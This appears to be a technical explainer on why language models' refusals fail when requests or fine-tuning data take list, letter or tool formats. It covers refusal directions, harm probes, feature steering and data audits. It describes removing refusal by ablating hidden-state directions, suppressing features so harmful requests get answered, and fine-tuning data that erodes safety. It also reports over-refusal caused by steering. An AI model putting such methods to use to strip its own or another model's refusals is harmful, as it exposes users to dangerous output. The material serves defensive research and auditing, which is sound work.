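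## Looking inside the model for the point where refusal fails

A paired test can show that a model refuses a harmful request in prose and answers it as a list, but not whether the model missed the harm in the list request or recognised it and answered anyway. Both faults occur with other kinds of rewording. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three jailbreak methods and found that one weakened a model's internal signs of refusal but not of harm, another weakened the signs of harm but not of refusal, and the third weakened both. An engineer therefore has to examine the model's hidden states to find out which signs a list request weakens.

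### The refusal direction

A model updates each token's hidden state, a vector, layer by layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple way to locate refusal in these vectors. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

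r = mean state (harmful) − mean state (harmless)

They took the states from the template tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. Each combination of layer and token position gives its own r, so they kept the one that best controlled refusal on another set of instructions.

Changing a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states in this way is called steering. To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues added r to the state x. To prevent it, they removed the part of x that lies along r:

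x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The removal stopped 13 chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, from refusing most harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and later work has found more than one direction involved in refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differ, although steering along them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A single direction is still a convenient measure of refusal, but a low reading on it doesn't prove that every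 refusal signal is gone.

The bigger difficulty for diagnosis is that r could reflect harm, refusal or a mixture, because chat models refuse most harmful instructions and accept most harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by taking readings at two tokens. Harmful requests tended to cluster together at the last token of the request, whether or not the model refused them, while requests at the last token of the template clustered by whether the model would refuse.

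Zhao and colleagues checked that the two readings measured different things by adding a question about whether the request could cause harm. When they steered a harmless request along the harm direction, the model's answer changed from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though the same steering makes a model refuse. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading while the harm reading stayed high. An engineer could use the same two readings to see which one drops when a request asks for a list.

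### Attention to the style words

Xiao and colleagues looked for a correlate of ASR inflation in the models' attention weights. For every request, they added up the attention that each token received across all layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) before the model began its answer. They then calculated

attention difference = mean attention to style tokens − mean attention to harmful-content tokens

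In the harmless example "Create a list of healthy snacks", this would compare "Create a list of" with "healthy snacks". They averaged the result over all requests for each of 35 models, leaving out GPT-4o-mini.

Models with a larger attention difference tended to have more ASR inflation. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.456 (p = 0.006), so one ranking accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Mistral's models were generally high on both measures and Gemma's low. Models in a family share much of their design and training, so the 35 models are not independent cases, and some other difference between Mistral and Gemma could produce the same correlation.

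The correlation disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues explain that models refused nearly everything in XSTest, so their inflation scores hardly differed. In MedSafetyBench, the attention differences hardly varied, with an average size of only 0.001. Yet nearly every model showed ASR inflation on that benchmark, which the attention account does not easily explain. Style patterns can evidently raise the ASR even when models give them almost no extra attention.

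Attention weights are weak evidence of cause. A large weight means the model draws heavily on a token's position, but it doesn't show what information came from there or whether later layers used it. Style patterns also tend to come at the start of a request, and position affects attention regardless of meaning. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the long-running dispute over whether attention explains a model's output. They measured attention without altering it, so the experiment can't show whether a model that attended less to "create a list of" would refuse more often.

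### A harm probe that stays near 70%

The grammar study by Klerings and colleagues alters the model's internal states, but it varies the grammar of the request, not the format of the answer. The increase in attack success rate from the command form to the grammatical form with the highest rate ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu-3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B. Larger models were not reliably better protected, since the larger model had the bigger increase in the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek families.

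To find out whether the models still recognised harm in the new forms, the researchers used a probe. It averaged the hidden states over a request's tokens and compared the result h with the average for harmful requests, μₕ, and for harmless ones, μ₀:

score = cos(h, μₕ) − cos(h, μ₀)

Klerings and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of the requests, all worded as commands, and tested it on the other 30% in all eight grammatical forms. A request counts as harmful if its score, averaged over the layers, is 0 or more. Accuracy was around 70% in every form, while the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely. They conclude that the models detect harm whatever the grammar but fail to act on it.

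An accuracy of 70% is modest when guessing gives 50%. The task was hard because the harmless requests were written to resemble the harmful ones, and a simple probe may miss information that the model itself can use. The test set was also small, with about 60 requests per form. That gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 points on a single split, though cross-validation narrows it somewhat.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same when the probe gets worse at recognizing harmful requests. Suppose it correctly labels 27 of 30 harmful commands and 15 of 30 harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If it then correctly labels 15 of 30 harmful conditionals and 27 of 30 harmless ones, overall accuracy is still 70%, but accuracy on harmful requests has fallen from 90% to 50%. Reporting accuracy separately for harmful requests, and especially for those the model answered, would show whether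 this happened.

Harm probes are also unreliable more generally, because they can depend on how a request is phrased. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that scored above 98% on familiar datasets and did far worse on new ones. They then replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content and kept the sentence structure. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests correctly and the rest as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had been relying heavily on phrasing. Klerings and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training only on commands, both harmful and harmless, so their probe couldn't use the command form to tell the two apart. Their result hints that models still recognize harm when the grammar changes, but a probe with 70% accuracy isn't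 enough to establish this on its own.

### Steering an "imperative" feature

The steering experiment offers more direct evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that separates the many concepts mixed in a hidden state. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Another language model labels each feature based on the text that activates it.

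Klerings and colleagues searched the first five layers of Gemma-2 2B for features that affect refusal and also respond to grammar. They measured the refusal signal R as the position of a hidden state along the refusal direction at layer 15. Using harmful conditional requests that the model had answered, they computed how strongly each feature would raise R:

effect of feature i = dᵢ · ∇R

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction and ∇R is the gradient of R at the earlier layer. They kept the 50 highest-ranked features that were more active in commands than in conditionals, then used the features' labels to pick the most promising ones. The main one, in layer 5, is labeled as relating to imperative verbs and commands.

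The model had answered 97 harmful requests across the seven other grammatical forms. When the researchers amplified the feature, it refused all 97. Three random features at the same setting turned an average of 18% into refusals. Suppressing the feature in 100 harmful commands, all of which the model had refused, produced harmful answers to only 8% and harmless answers to 23%. Similar features in two larger models gave comparable results:

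| Model | Harmful requests refused after amplification | Harmless lookalikes refused after amplification | Refused commands answered harmfully after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 55.4% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 97.2% | 57.5% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2% | 43.6% | 3.1% |

The first two columns cover requests that the model had answered before steering.

The random features are a weak control, so the gap between 100% and 18% is less decisive than it looks. The researchers chose the imperative feature because it raises the refusal signal, then set its strength high enough to push that signal past the average for refused requests. A feature selected this way should cause refusals whatever it represents. The random features went through neither step. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows that some features cross the refusal threshold at much lower strengths than others, so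 even the same numerical setting doesn't make two features comparable. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) accordingly compares interventions matched in strength. The 18% isn't a standard noise level either, since steering a random feature in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduced refusals to almost none. A fairer control would use features that raise the refusal signal equally but have nothing to do with grammar.

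It is also uncertain whether the feature represents command grammar. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that a label may describe when a feature is active, not what it causes. Klerings and colleagues treat the labels as rough guides for a similar reason. In their appendix, amplifying a feature labelled as phrases or questions beginning with "how to" made the model refuse 90.7% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and amplifying one labelled as queries for information had the same effect on 78.4%. The model may be responding to something broader, such as a request for instructions.

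The model still refused most commands when the imperative feature was suppressed. Without any steering, it also refused 98 of 100 harmful declarative requests and 76 of 100 conditional ones, none of which are commands. These results give little support to the "necessary" part of Klerings and colleagues' claim that syntax is necessary but not sufficient for refusal. The suppression experiment can't rule out a large role for grammar, though, because other features may carry the same information.

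Amplifying the feature also made the model refuse about half of the harmless lookalikes it had answered before. The researchers took this as a sign that refusal combines a grammatical signal with a harm signal, which would be weaker in harmless requests. As a check, they gave three models 60 everyday commands, and the models refused at most 1%, so a command alone doesn't trigger refusal. Distinguishing a grammatical signal from a general push towards refusing would also require testing those commands with the feature amplified.

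The steering results show that changing an early feature can control refusal, which makes it plausible that wording affects refusal through such features. The main experiment used a model with only 2 billion parameters, but the link between wording and refusal also appears in a larger one. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) removed refusal in all seven held-out cases in a 27-billion-parameter model by replacing hidden states from a statement with those from the matching question.

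### Closer evidence from single letters and tool calls

Two recent studies vary the form of the answer, which makes them more relevant to list-making. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked models 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both as open questions and as multiple-choice questions with an instruction to answer with a single letter. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that Llama refused in most of its ten open-ended attempts.

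Most of the drop in refusal came from the instruction to answer with a single letter. For questions that Llama usually refused, the typical first word of a refusal had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. Adding the single-letter instruction cut this to about 0.05, while a sentence that only described the task as multiple choice had much less effect. At layer 11, the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the refusal direction also fell, from 0.11 to 0.12 for the open questions to about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts.

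To test the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes somewhat with refusing, but it restored only about a tenth of the probability that Llama gave the refusal word without the format instruction. In Qwen, switching off the heads did not bring refusal back. The study also has no separate measure of harm, so it can't show whether the models still recognised the danger. A letter also discloses less than an explanation, which might itself make refusal less likely.

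Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, measured harm separately. They compared ordinary answers with tool calls (structured commands that software carries out) in eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points when the models had tools and were told to use them.

They also moved from conversation to tool calls in steps. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of harmful requests in conversation and 96.3% with a system prompt that encouraged tool use but offered no tools. When the tools were visible but the model was instructed to reply in words, it refused 39.5% if the system prompt still told it to make a call and 55.1% if it did not. When it had to call a tool, it refused 9.6%. Showing the model the tools was therefore enough to weaken refusal, even when it did not have to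 call one.

Rodríguez and colleagues could still measure a request's harmfulness inside the models in both the conversational and tool settings. But at the same measured level of harm, a model was less likely to refuse in the tool setting, and it began refusing only at a substantially higher level. This is the best evidence so far that an output format can interfere with the step from recognising harm to refusing. However, a tool call differs from a list in important ways, because it performs an action and follows a special syntax. The study also scored conversational answers with a judge model and tool use with a program that looked for particular calls, so part of the measured gap could come from the difference in scoring.

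### An experiment for lists

The grammar results don't necessarily apply to lists, partly because "create a list of" is a command, and a list habit would have to overcome whatever protection that phrasing provides. Testing for such a habit requires requests with the same grammar, such as the prose and list pairs in the earlier test design, along with matching harmless pairs.

The informative pairs are those in which a model refuses a harmful request for prose but answers the same request for a list. About 100 of them would be enough to estimate how often the model still recognises the harm, to within about 10 percentage points. In the worked example, 34 of 400 pairs were of this kind, so finding 100 at that rate would take nearly 1,200 pairs. Most released models probably show a smaller effect and would need even more. It would be easier to start with a chat model tuned on lists, which should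 yield more such pairs, and compare it with the same model before that tuning.

For every request, the researcher would read the harm signal at the last token of the request and the refusal signal at the last token of the template. A third reading, a few tokens into the answer, would catch a failure that begins only once the list is under way. The possible results point to different faults:

| Harm reading for lists | Refusal reading before the answer | Likely fault |
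|---|---|---|
| Lower than for prose | Lower than for prose | The model doesn't recognise the harm in a list request |
| Same as for prose | Lower than for prose | The model recognises the harm but doesn't turn it into a refusal |
| Same as for prose | Same as for prose | The list takes over after the answer begins |

The harm probe needs training on both formats, with the same mix of harmful and harmless requests in each. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a probe meant to detect whether a prompt came from a test misclassified 94.5% of ordinary prompts rewritten in a test format. Training on pairs that separated format from purpose cut the error to 7.2%. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) also recommends removing whatever the format predicts from the hidden states and running the probe again. For lists, the researcher should also test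 on new topics and report the results for harmful and harmless requests separately.

These readings would still be correlations. To test for causation, the researcher could replace hidden states from a list request with those from its prose version, one layer at a time, and see where refusal returns. The reverse swap should remove refusal from the prose version. The researcher could also swap states between two prose paraphrases to measure how much the procedure itself disturbs the model, and between list and prose versions of harmless requests to check whether it makes the model refuse everything.

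A swap that restores refusal might work only because it erases the instruction to write a list. So the researcher would also apply the same swap to harmless list requests. If the model still answers those with lists but now refuses the harmful ones, the swapped layer is a good place to look for the fault. If the harmless answers turn into prose, the swap has removed the list format along with the failure, and the researcher can't yet tell whether refusal returned only because the format was gone.

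## Checking fine-tuning data for formats that weaken refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals, so a firm that plans to tune one on its help-desk answers can't rely on screening them for dangerous content. The firm needs to estimate how each example would change the model, then check whether the most damaging examples share a format.

### Estimating the effect of one example

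He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, made such estimates from gradients. During training, a number called the loss measures how badly the model predicts an answer. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise it fastest, so each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. This lowers the loss and makes the answer more likely.

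Let z be a harmless training example, and let z′ be a harmful request paired with an answer that complies. If training changes the parameters slightly, from θ to θ′, the loss ℓ on the harmful pair becomes approximately

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ′ − θ)

One training step on the harmless example, with a step size of η, gives θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ). Putting this into the first formula and rearranging gives

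ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ)

The left side is how much a training step on the harmless example lowers the loss on the harmful answer. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the right side is positive, and learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely, even if the two texts have no subject or words in common.

The estimate is first-order, meaning it treats the loss as linear near the current parameters, which is reasonable for one small step. But He et al. computed it only at the start of training, and their runs took 25 steps (100 examples in batches of 20, repeated five times), so the ranking could become less accurate as training continues.

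They scaled the gradients to remove a bias towards short answers and computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually shows whether it will refuse.

### Why the ranking needs a safe anchor

An anchor is a reference set that every training example is compared with. The harmful anchor consisted of ten harmful requests with compliant answers, and the safe anchor had the same ten requests with safe answers. He and colleagues averaged the gradients in each anchor and gave every harmless example z the score

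score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g(z) is the example's gradient. A high score means that the example favours compliance over refusal.

A made-up case shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose gradients have only two components, with g_harm = (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe = (0.6, 0.8). An example with the gradient (0.71, 0.71) has a similarity of 0.99 to both anchors, so its score is 0, and it makes compliance and refusal more likely by the same amount. An example with the gradient (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.80 to the harmful anchor and 0.60 to the safe one, so its score is 0.2. The second example is the one to worry about, although the first would look worse if we compared them only to the harmful anchor.

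The same thing seems to happen with real gradients. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked and the 100 lowest-ranked examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions with answers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after each kind of tuning.

| Dataset | Anchors | Highest-ranked 100 | Lowest-ranked 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
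| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With only the harmful anchor, the examples ranked safest did more damage than those ranked most harmful. Adding the safe anchor corrected the ranking in both datasets.

The choice and number of anchor examples also affect the results. When the anchors were harmful requests about hate speech instead of illegal activities, fine-tuning on the highest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 40.2%. Cutting the harmful anchor set from ten examples to five lowered the ASR from 54.8% to 17.1%, so a very small anchor set can miss much of the risk.

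### Lists and mathematics in the selected examples

Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023, so its rates are historical. Before tuning, it had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on 520 harmful requests, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the ASR to 13.0%. Tuning on 100 examples selected because their hidden state at the last token resembled that of a harmful answer raised it to 71.0%. This method is simpler than the two-anchor ranking, which reached 66.5%. On Dolly, the two-anchor ranking produced a higher ASR, 53.3%, compared with 31.8% for hidden-state selection and 8.2% for random examples.

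The hidden-state method needs less computation but is less reliable. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the examples it rated most harmful did less damage (18.3%) than the ones it rated least harmful (47.3%). The two-anchor ranking got the order right, with 53.4% for the examples it rated most harmful and 19.4% for the least. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was similar after training on either selection, which suggests that a team could drop the riskier examples without losing much of what it wanted the model to learn.

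When He and colleagues read the selected Alpaca examples, they found mostly lists and mathematics. All of the top hidden-state picks were lists or bullet points. The top 100 picks from the two-anchor ranking included 45 requests for lists when the anchors were about illegal activities, and 32 mathematics or unit-conversion questions when they were about hate speech. To test whether these formats weakened refusal, the researchers picked list and mathematics examples by keyword, without ranking them. They also took random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start.

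| 100 examples used for tuning | Average ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Lists only | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Mathematics only | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Random examples with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% | 3.0 |

The rewriting test is the most informative about format because it kept the requests and most of the content the same. The paper's text says the attack success rate doubled, but its figures show a fourfold increase. The rewriting turned the answers into lists but also made 100 varied answers start in much the same way, so either change could explain the increase.

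### How much the results vary between runs

Each average in the table covers five runs, and the standard deviations show how much those runs differed. A random set of 100 Alpaca examples might leave a model nearly intact or push its ASR above 20%. For the two-anchor selection from Dolly, the standard deviation was 17.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval around the average of 53.3% runs from about 32% to 75%. That is still well above the result for random examples, but a team that tuned and tested its model only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

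Batch size also mattered. The most damaging GSM8K examples did much less harm in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20. He et al. suggest that a ranking based on single examples suits small batches better. Larger batches also mean fewer updates for the same number of passes through the data, which could alone explain the result.

The selected examples also weakened refusal in models that weren't used to select them. Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 57.0% after fine-tuning on examples selected using hidden states, compared with 25.9% after fine-tuning on random examples. The gap was smaller for Gemma-7B, at 49.3% compared with 34.2%.

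Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied this kind of ranking to all 939,343 examples of the Tulu 3 fine-tuning data in about an hour on eight H100 chips. To save time, they used a small model and computed gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. After they removed the highest-scoring 20%, models trained on the rest were harder to attack with machine-optimised strings. The ASR fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. When a language model instead chose the 20% by judging how safe the content looked, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%, close to the rates with no filtering.

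Reddy and colleagues compared each example only with unsafe answers, and their method still did better than the two-anchor ranking. They used 43,469 unsafe answers, sorted into clusters, whereas the earlier study took the average of ten. The safe anchor may therefore matter most when the harmful anchor is built from few answers, though the methods also differ in other ways. The main tests used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and did not compare harmful requests in different formats, so they don't show whether the filtering protects against requests for lists.

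The researchers highlight several patterns in the removed data, including failed runs of Python code, arithmetic word problems and simple coding tasks. They suggest that very direct answers may teach a model to comply at once, but they call these patterns suggestive and have not tested them separately.

### Finding a damaging cluster without harmful examples

If harmless data can weaken refusals just by being uniform, a team shouldn't need harmful examples for comparison to find it. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by sorting Alpaca into 20 clusters according to Llama-2-7B-Chat's hidden states, and the clusters corresponded to different question formats. Tuning the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of lists did 15.7% more damage, by their measure, than tuning it on the 100 examples most similar to harmful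 ones. A cluster from Dolly did 16.3% more damage than the Dolly examples most similar to harmful ones.

They attribute this to overfitting, in which a model fits a narrow set of examples too closely and loses other behaviour. They also checked whether these examples were already in the model's training data, and found little sign that they were.

The Dolly cluster supports the idea that uniformity matters more than numbering. Its published examples are mostly short classification answers, such as names sorted into singers and DJs, with one item per line and no numbers. But the study reports results for only one cluster from each dataset, and the researchers chose the Alpaca cluster because it contained lists. A fairer test would tune the model on several equally uniform clusters, some with lists and some without.

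*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmless examples that stand out from the rest of a dataset can also weaken refusals. This may still fit the uniformity explanation even though the examples were outliers, because over 90% of those in the paper's first selection had very short answers, which made the selection fairly uniform.

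Hsiung and colleagues also propose that fine-tuning weakens refusal more when the new data resembles the examples that originally taught the model to refuse. They built chat models from Llama-2-7B, using either the 5,000 refusal examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data or the 5,000 least similar. After fine-tuning on 100 lists, the model trained on similar refusal examples gave harmful answers 74.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the other model. With 1,000 refusal examples instead of 5,000, the figures were 78.3% and 76.7%.

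Those gaps are small, and the paper's tables don't report variation between runs. Some Gemma-2 models showed larger gaps, up to 13.7 points. Similarity may therefore play a part, but the lists removed most of the protection from both Llama-2-7B models, which had given harmful answers only about 7% of the time before tuning. It is also unclear what the similarity consists of. It can't be layout, because the refusal examples printed in the paper are long paragraphs of prose.

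### Training in one style and testing in another

In a controlled experiment, Xiao and colleagues varied the style of the training data but kept its subjects the same. They took 1,000 Alpaca instructions, none of which involved lists or poems, and reduced each to its core request. They then added a request for a list or a poem, either before or after the core request, and GPT-4o wrote an answer to every version. Together with the original varied instructions, this made five training styles. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each style, then tested every copy on the harmful requests from their 36-model test, written in the same five styles and as the core request alone.

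They also mixed each training style with the plain core requests, in shares of 0%, 50% and 100%, and ran everything three times. Every training style raised the ASR to some extent. The increase was sharpest when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data, so a model tuned on poems became especially likely to answer harmful requests for poems. The increase was already noticeable at the first checkpoint, after 0.4 of a pass through the data, or about three updates. Placing the style pattern before or after the request made little difference.

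Training on lists raised the attack success rate the most overall, including on requests that didn't ask for lists. The varied instructions raised it the least. Mixing in plain requests substantially reduced the damage from matching styles. Since the total stayed at 1,000 examples, adding plain requests also meant using fewer lists, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the share of lists from the effect of their number.

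The model had evidently learned something about lists in general, not just to comply after particular words such as "Create a list to". When Xiao and colleagues tested it on harmful requests that asked for a list in different words, the attack success rate still rose significantly. The rise was considerably smaller when a request shared words with the training data but did not ask for a list. A team that searches its data only for a fixed phrase will therefore miss part of the problem.

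In a larger experiment, the researchers tuned three models on 10,000 examples per style and tested each on harmful requests in the style it had trained on. The table shows the change in ASR, in percentage points, when they added no safety examples.

| Style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
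| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |

Legal documents did the most damage in all three models, while lists ranked fourth, fifth and fourth out of the six styles. The styles had different ASRs before tuning, and one that already defeats refusals has less room to get worse, which may explain some of the low figures for Shakespearean English. Even so, lists don't stand out in this table, which doesn't measure the spillover to other styles that set them apart in the smaller experiment.

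### When itemised answers make a model safer

Other researchers have found that lists in fine-tuning data can protect refusals. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on medical, coding and science data. They then had a language model rewrite the answers as detailed, itemised Markdown without changing their meaning, and fine-tuned the models again. The table shows the share of 5,000 plainly worded harmful questions that received unsafe answers.

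| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Medical, original | 15.3% | 41.2% | 11.1% |
| Medical, itemised | 4.5% | 37.7% | 6.3% |
| Code, original | 4.3% | 29.8% | 3.2% |
| Code, itemised | 2.7% | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| Science, original | 3.7% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
| Science, itemised | 1.5% | 12.2% | 5.3% |

Rewriting improved safety in eight of the nine comparisons, though some of the differences were small. The exception was Qwen2 on code, where itemised answers made the model slightly less safe.

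*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* also tested the reverse, turning itemised answers about Singapore into plain paragraphs. This alone had little effect, but also removing phrases such as "as an AI" raised the unsafe share for Llama-3 from 3.1% to 39.3%. About 15% of the original answers contained such phrases, and these answers usually began by declining, for example with "I'm sorry", before giving general information. Removing the phrases therefore took most of the refusals out of the data. A team that deletes apologetic answers to tidy up its dataset could accidentally remove refusals in the same way.

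Instructions that give the model a role can also affect refusal. The medical data included an instruction to act as a medical professional. With itemised answers, removing that instruction cut Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers to adversarial requests from 70.3% to 45.7%, but made almost no difference for the other two models.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect of format to how familiar the answers are to the model. Chat models often learn from text that other chat models wrote, so they tend to use the same itemised layout. Rewriting the medical answers in that layout cut Llama-3's training loss from 1.23 to 0.55. Familiar answers should require smaller changes to the model and so leave its refusals more intact. This fits an earlier finding by Bach and colleagues that examples with an unexpected format cause the largest updates. But loss is a poor guide to how much different datasets weaken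 refusal. The original code data had a lower loss than the Singapore data (0.46 against 0.97), yet it left Llama-3 far more open to adversarial requests (73.4% unsafe responses against 29.0%).

### Are lists special?

He and colleagues made a model much less safe by turning answers into lists, while Li and colleagues usually made models safer with a similar change. The studies differ in their models, datasets and training methods, so the contradiction may have several causes, plausibly including how the answers begin. The damaging lists from Alpaca mostly start with "1.", while the three sample answers that guided the Markdown rewriting all have a sentence or more of prose before the first item. Refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens, so training on answers that begin with a number may weaken it more than training on lists that follow an introduction. No study covered here has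 tested this directly.

Uniformity could explain many of the other results. A hundred answers that start with "1." share the same opening, and a set of legal documents or short classifications may too. Varied instructions did the least damage in the grid by Xiao and colleagues. Mathematics did more damage than lists in Alpaca, which also suggests that numbering isn't the main problem. Lists may turn up so often because they are common in instruction data and nearly always start the same way.

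The spillover from lists to other styles is harder to explain, because the poem training set was also uniform but weakened refusal less across styles. A list of steps looks more like the practical instructions that would answer many harmful requests, so training on lists might strengthen that kind of answer more generally. The evidence therefore supports treating any uniform format as a risk and giving some extra attention to lists that begin without an introduction.

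### An audit before tuning

A team can begin by recording the first few tokens of each training answer, its layout, its length and whether it includes a refusal. One useful summary is the sum Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of answers that start with token i. Huang and colleagues applied this sum to refusals. If 70% of the help-desk answers start with "1" and the rest are spread evenly over ten other tokens, the sum is about 0.50, compared with 0.09 if all eleven tokens were equally common. A sum of 0.50 is a reason to look further, but no study has established a safe limit.

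The next step is to score the examples with the two-anchor ranking, using several kinds of harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) describes an alternative that measures how far each example shifts the model's hidden states along a direction linked to compliance. Tuning on the 1,000 examples this method ranked safest made models safer than they were before tuning.

With either method, the team should compare the highest-scoring examples with the whole dataset. If 60% of the highest-scoring examples are lists and so are 55% of all examples, the ranking gives little evidence about whether lists weaken refusal. If every example in the dataset is a list, the ranking gives no evidence either way, because there are no other formats to compare.

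The audit therefore also needs a few trial runs on altered copies of the data. All runs should use the same number of updates and, where possible, the same requests.

| Altered copy | Compare it with | What a lower ASR would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The same answers in varied prose | The original data | The list format contributes to the damage |
| The same lists after varied introductory sentences | The original data | The uniform opening contributes |
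| The highest-scoring 20% removed | A random 20% removed | The ranking finds damaging examples |

If a language model rewrites the answers, the new text may also be more familiar than the original to the model being fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on an extra copy of the data, with the lists reworded but still starting with "1.", would show how much of the effect comes from the rewording.

The team then tests the model before tuning and every tuned model on pairs of harmful requests that differ only in whether they ask for prose or a list. It also tests some requests in other styles, to see whether any effect spreads to them, and harmless requests, to detect over-refusal. The team should also check how well each model does the help-desk task, since a safer model that gives worse answers may be no use to the firm.

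Each copy needs several runs with different random seeds. If the ASR varies between runs as much as it did for random Alpaca examples, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, five runs per copy can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Twenty runs per copy would lower that to about 5.5 points. This is practical for small datasets. For large ones, the team can run the trials on a sample, though a sample may weaken refusal less than the full set.

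If a model tuned on one of the altered copies has a low attack success rate and performs the task well, the team can use that copy. If none of the copies meets both conditions, changing the format isn't enough, and the team will have to add safety examples to the training data.

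## Training refusals that hold across formats

A team that adds safety examples has to choose their format. The help-desk firm could copy refusals from a public dataset as they are, or first rewrite the harmful requests to ask for numbered steps, like the rest of its data. It could also change the training procedure so that tuning disturbs refusals less. A developer that builds a model from scratch has more choices because it also controls the wording of the refusals and the pretraining text.

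### Matching safety examples to the tuning data

Xiao and colleagues compared several of these choices. Their method, SafeStyle, takes 50 harmful requests with refusals and rewrites them in the style of the tuning data. If a firm tunes on 10,000 requests for lists, the 50 harmful requests are also phrased as requests for lists. For data in mixed styles, GPT-4o extracts the style patterns, and the method includes common two-word phrases from those patterns in the safety examples.

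The table adds the repairs to their experiment with 10,000 tuning examples per style. It shows the change in Llama-3.1-8B's ASR in percentage points. A negative number means the tuned model was safer than the original.

| Repair | List | Poem | Legal document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +56.7 |
| Ordinary safety examples | −3.2 | +16.6 | +9.6 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.6 |
| Limits on early tokens | +0.5 | +0.6 | −6.5 |
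| Freezing the layers most relevant to safety | +15.5 | +25.3 | +31.8 |
| A safety prompt added only after tuning | +2.0 | +11.2 | +31.0 |

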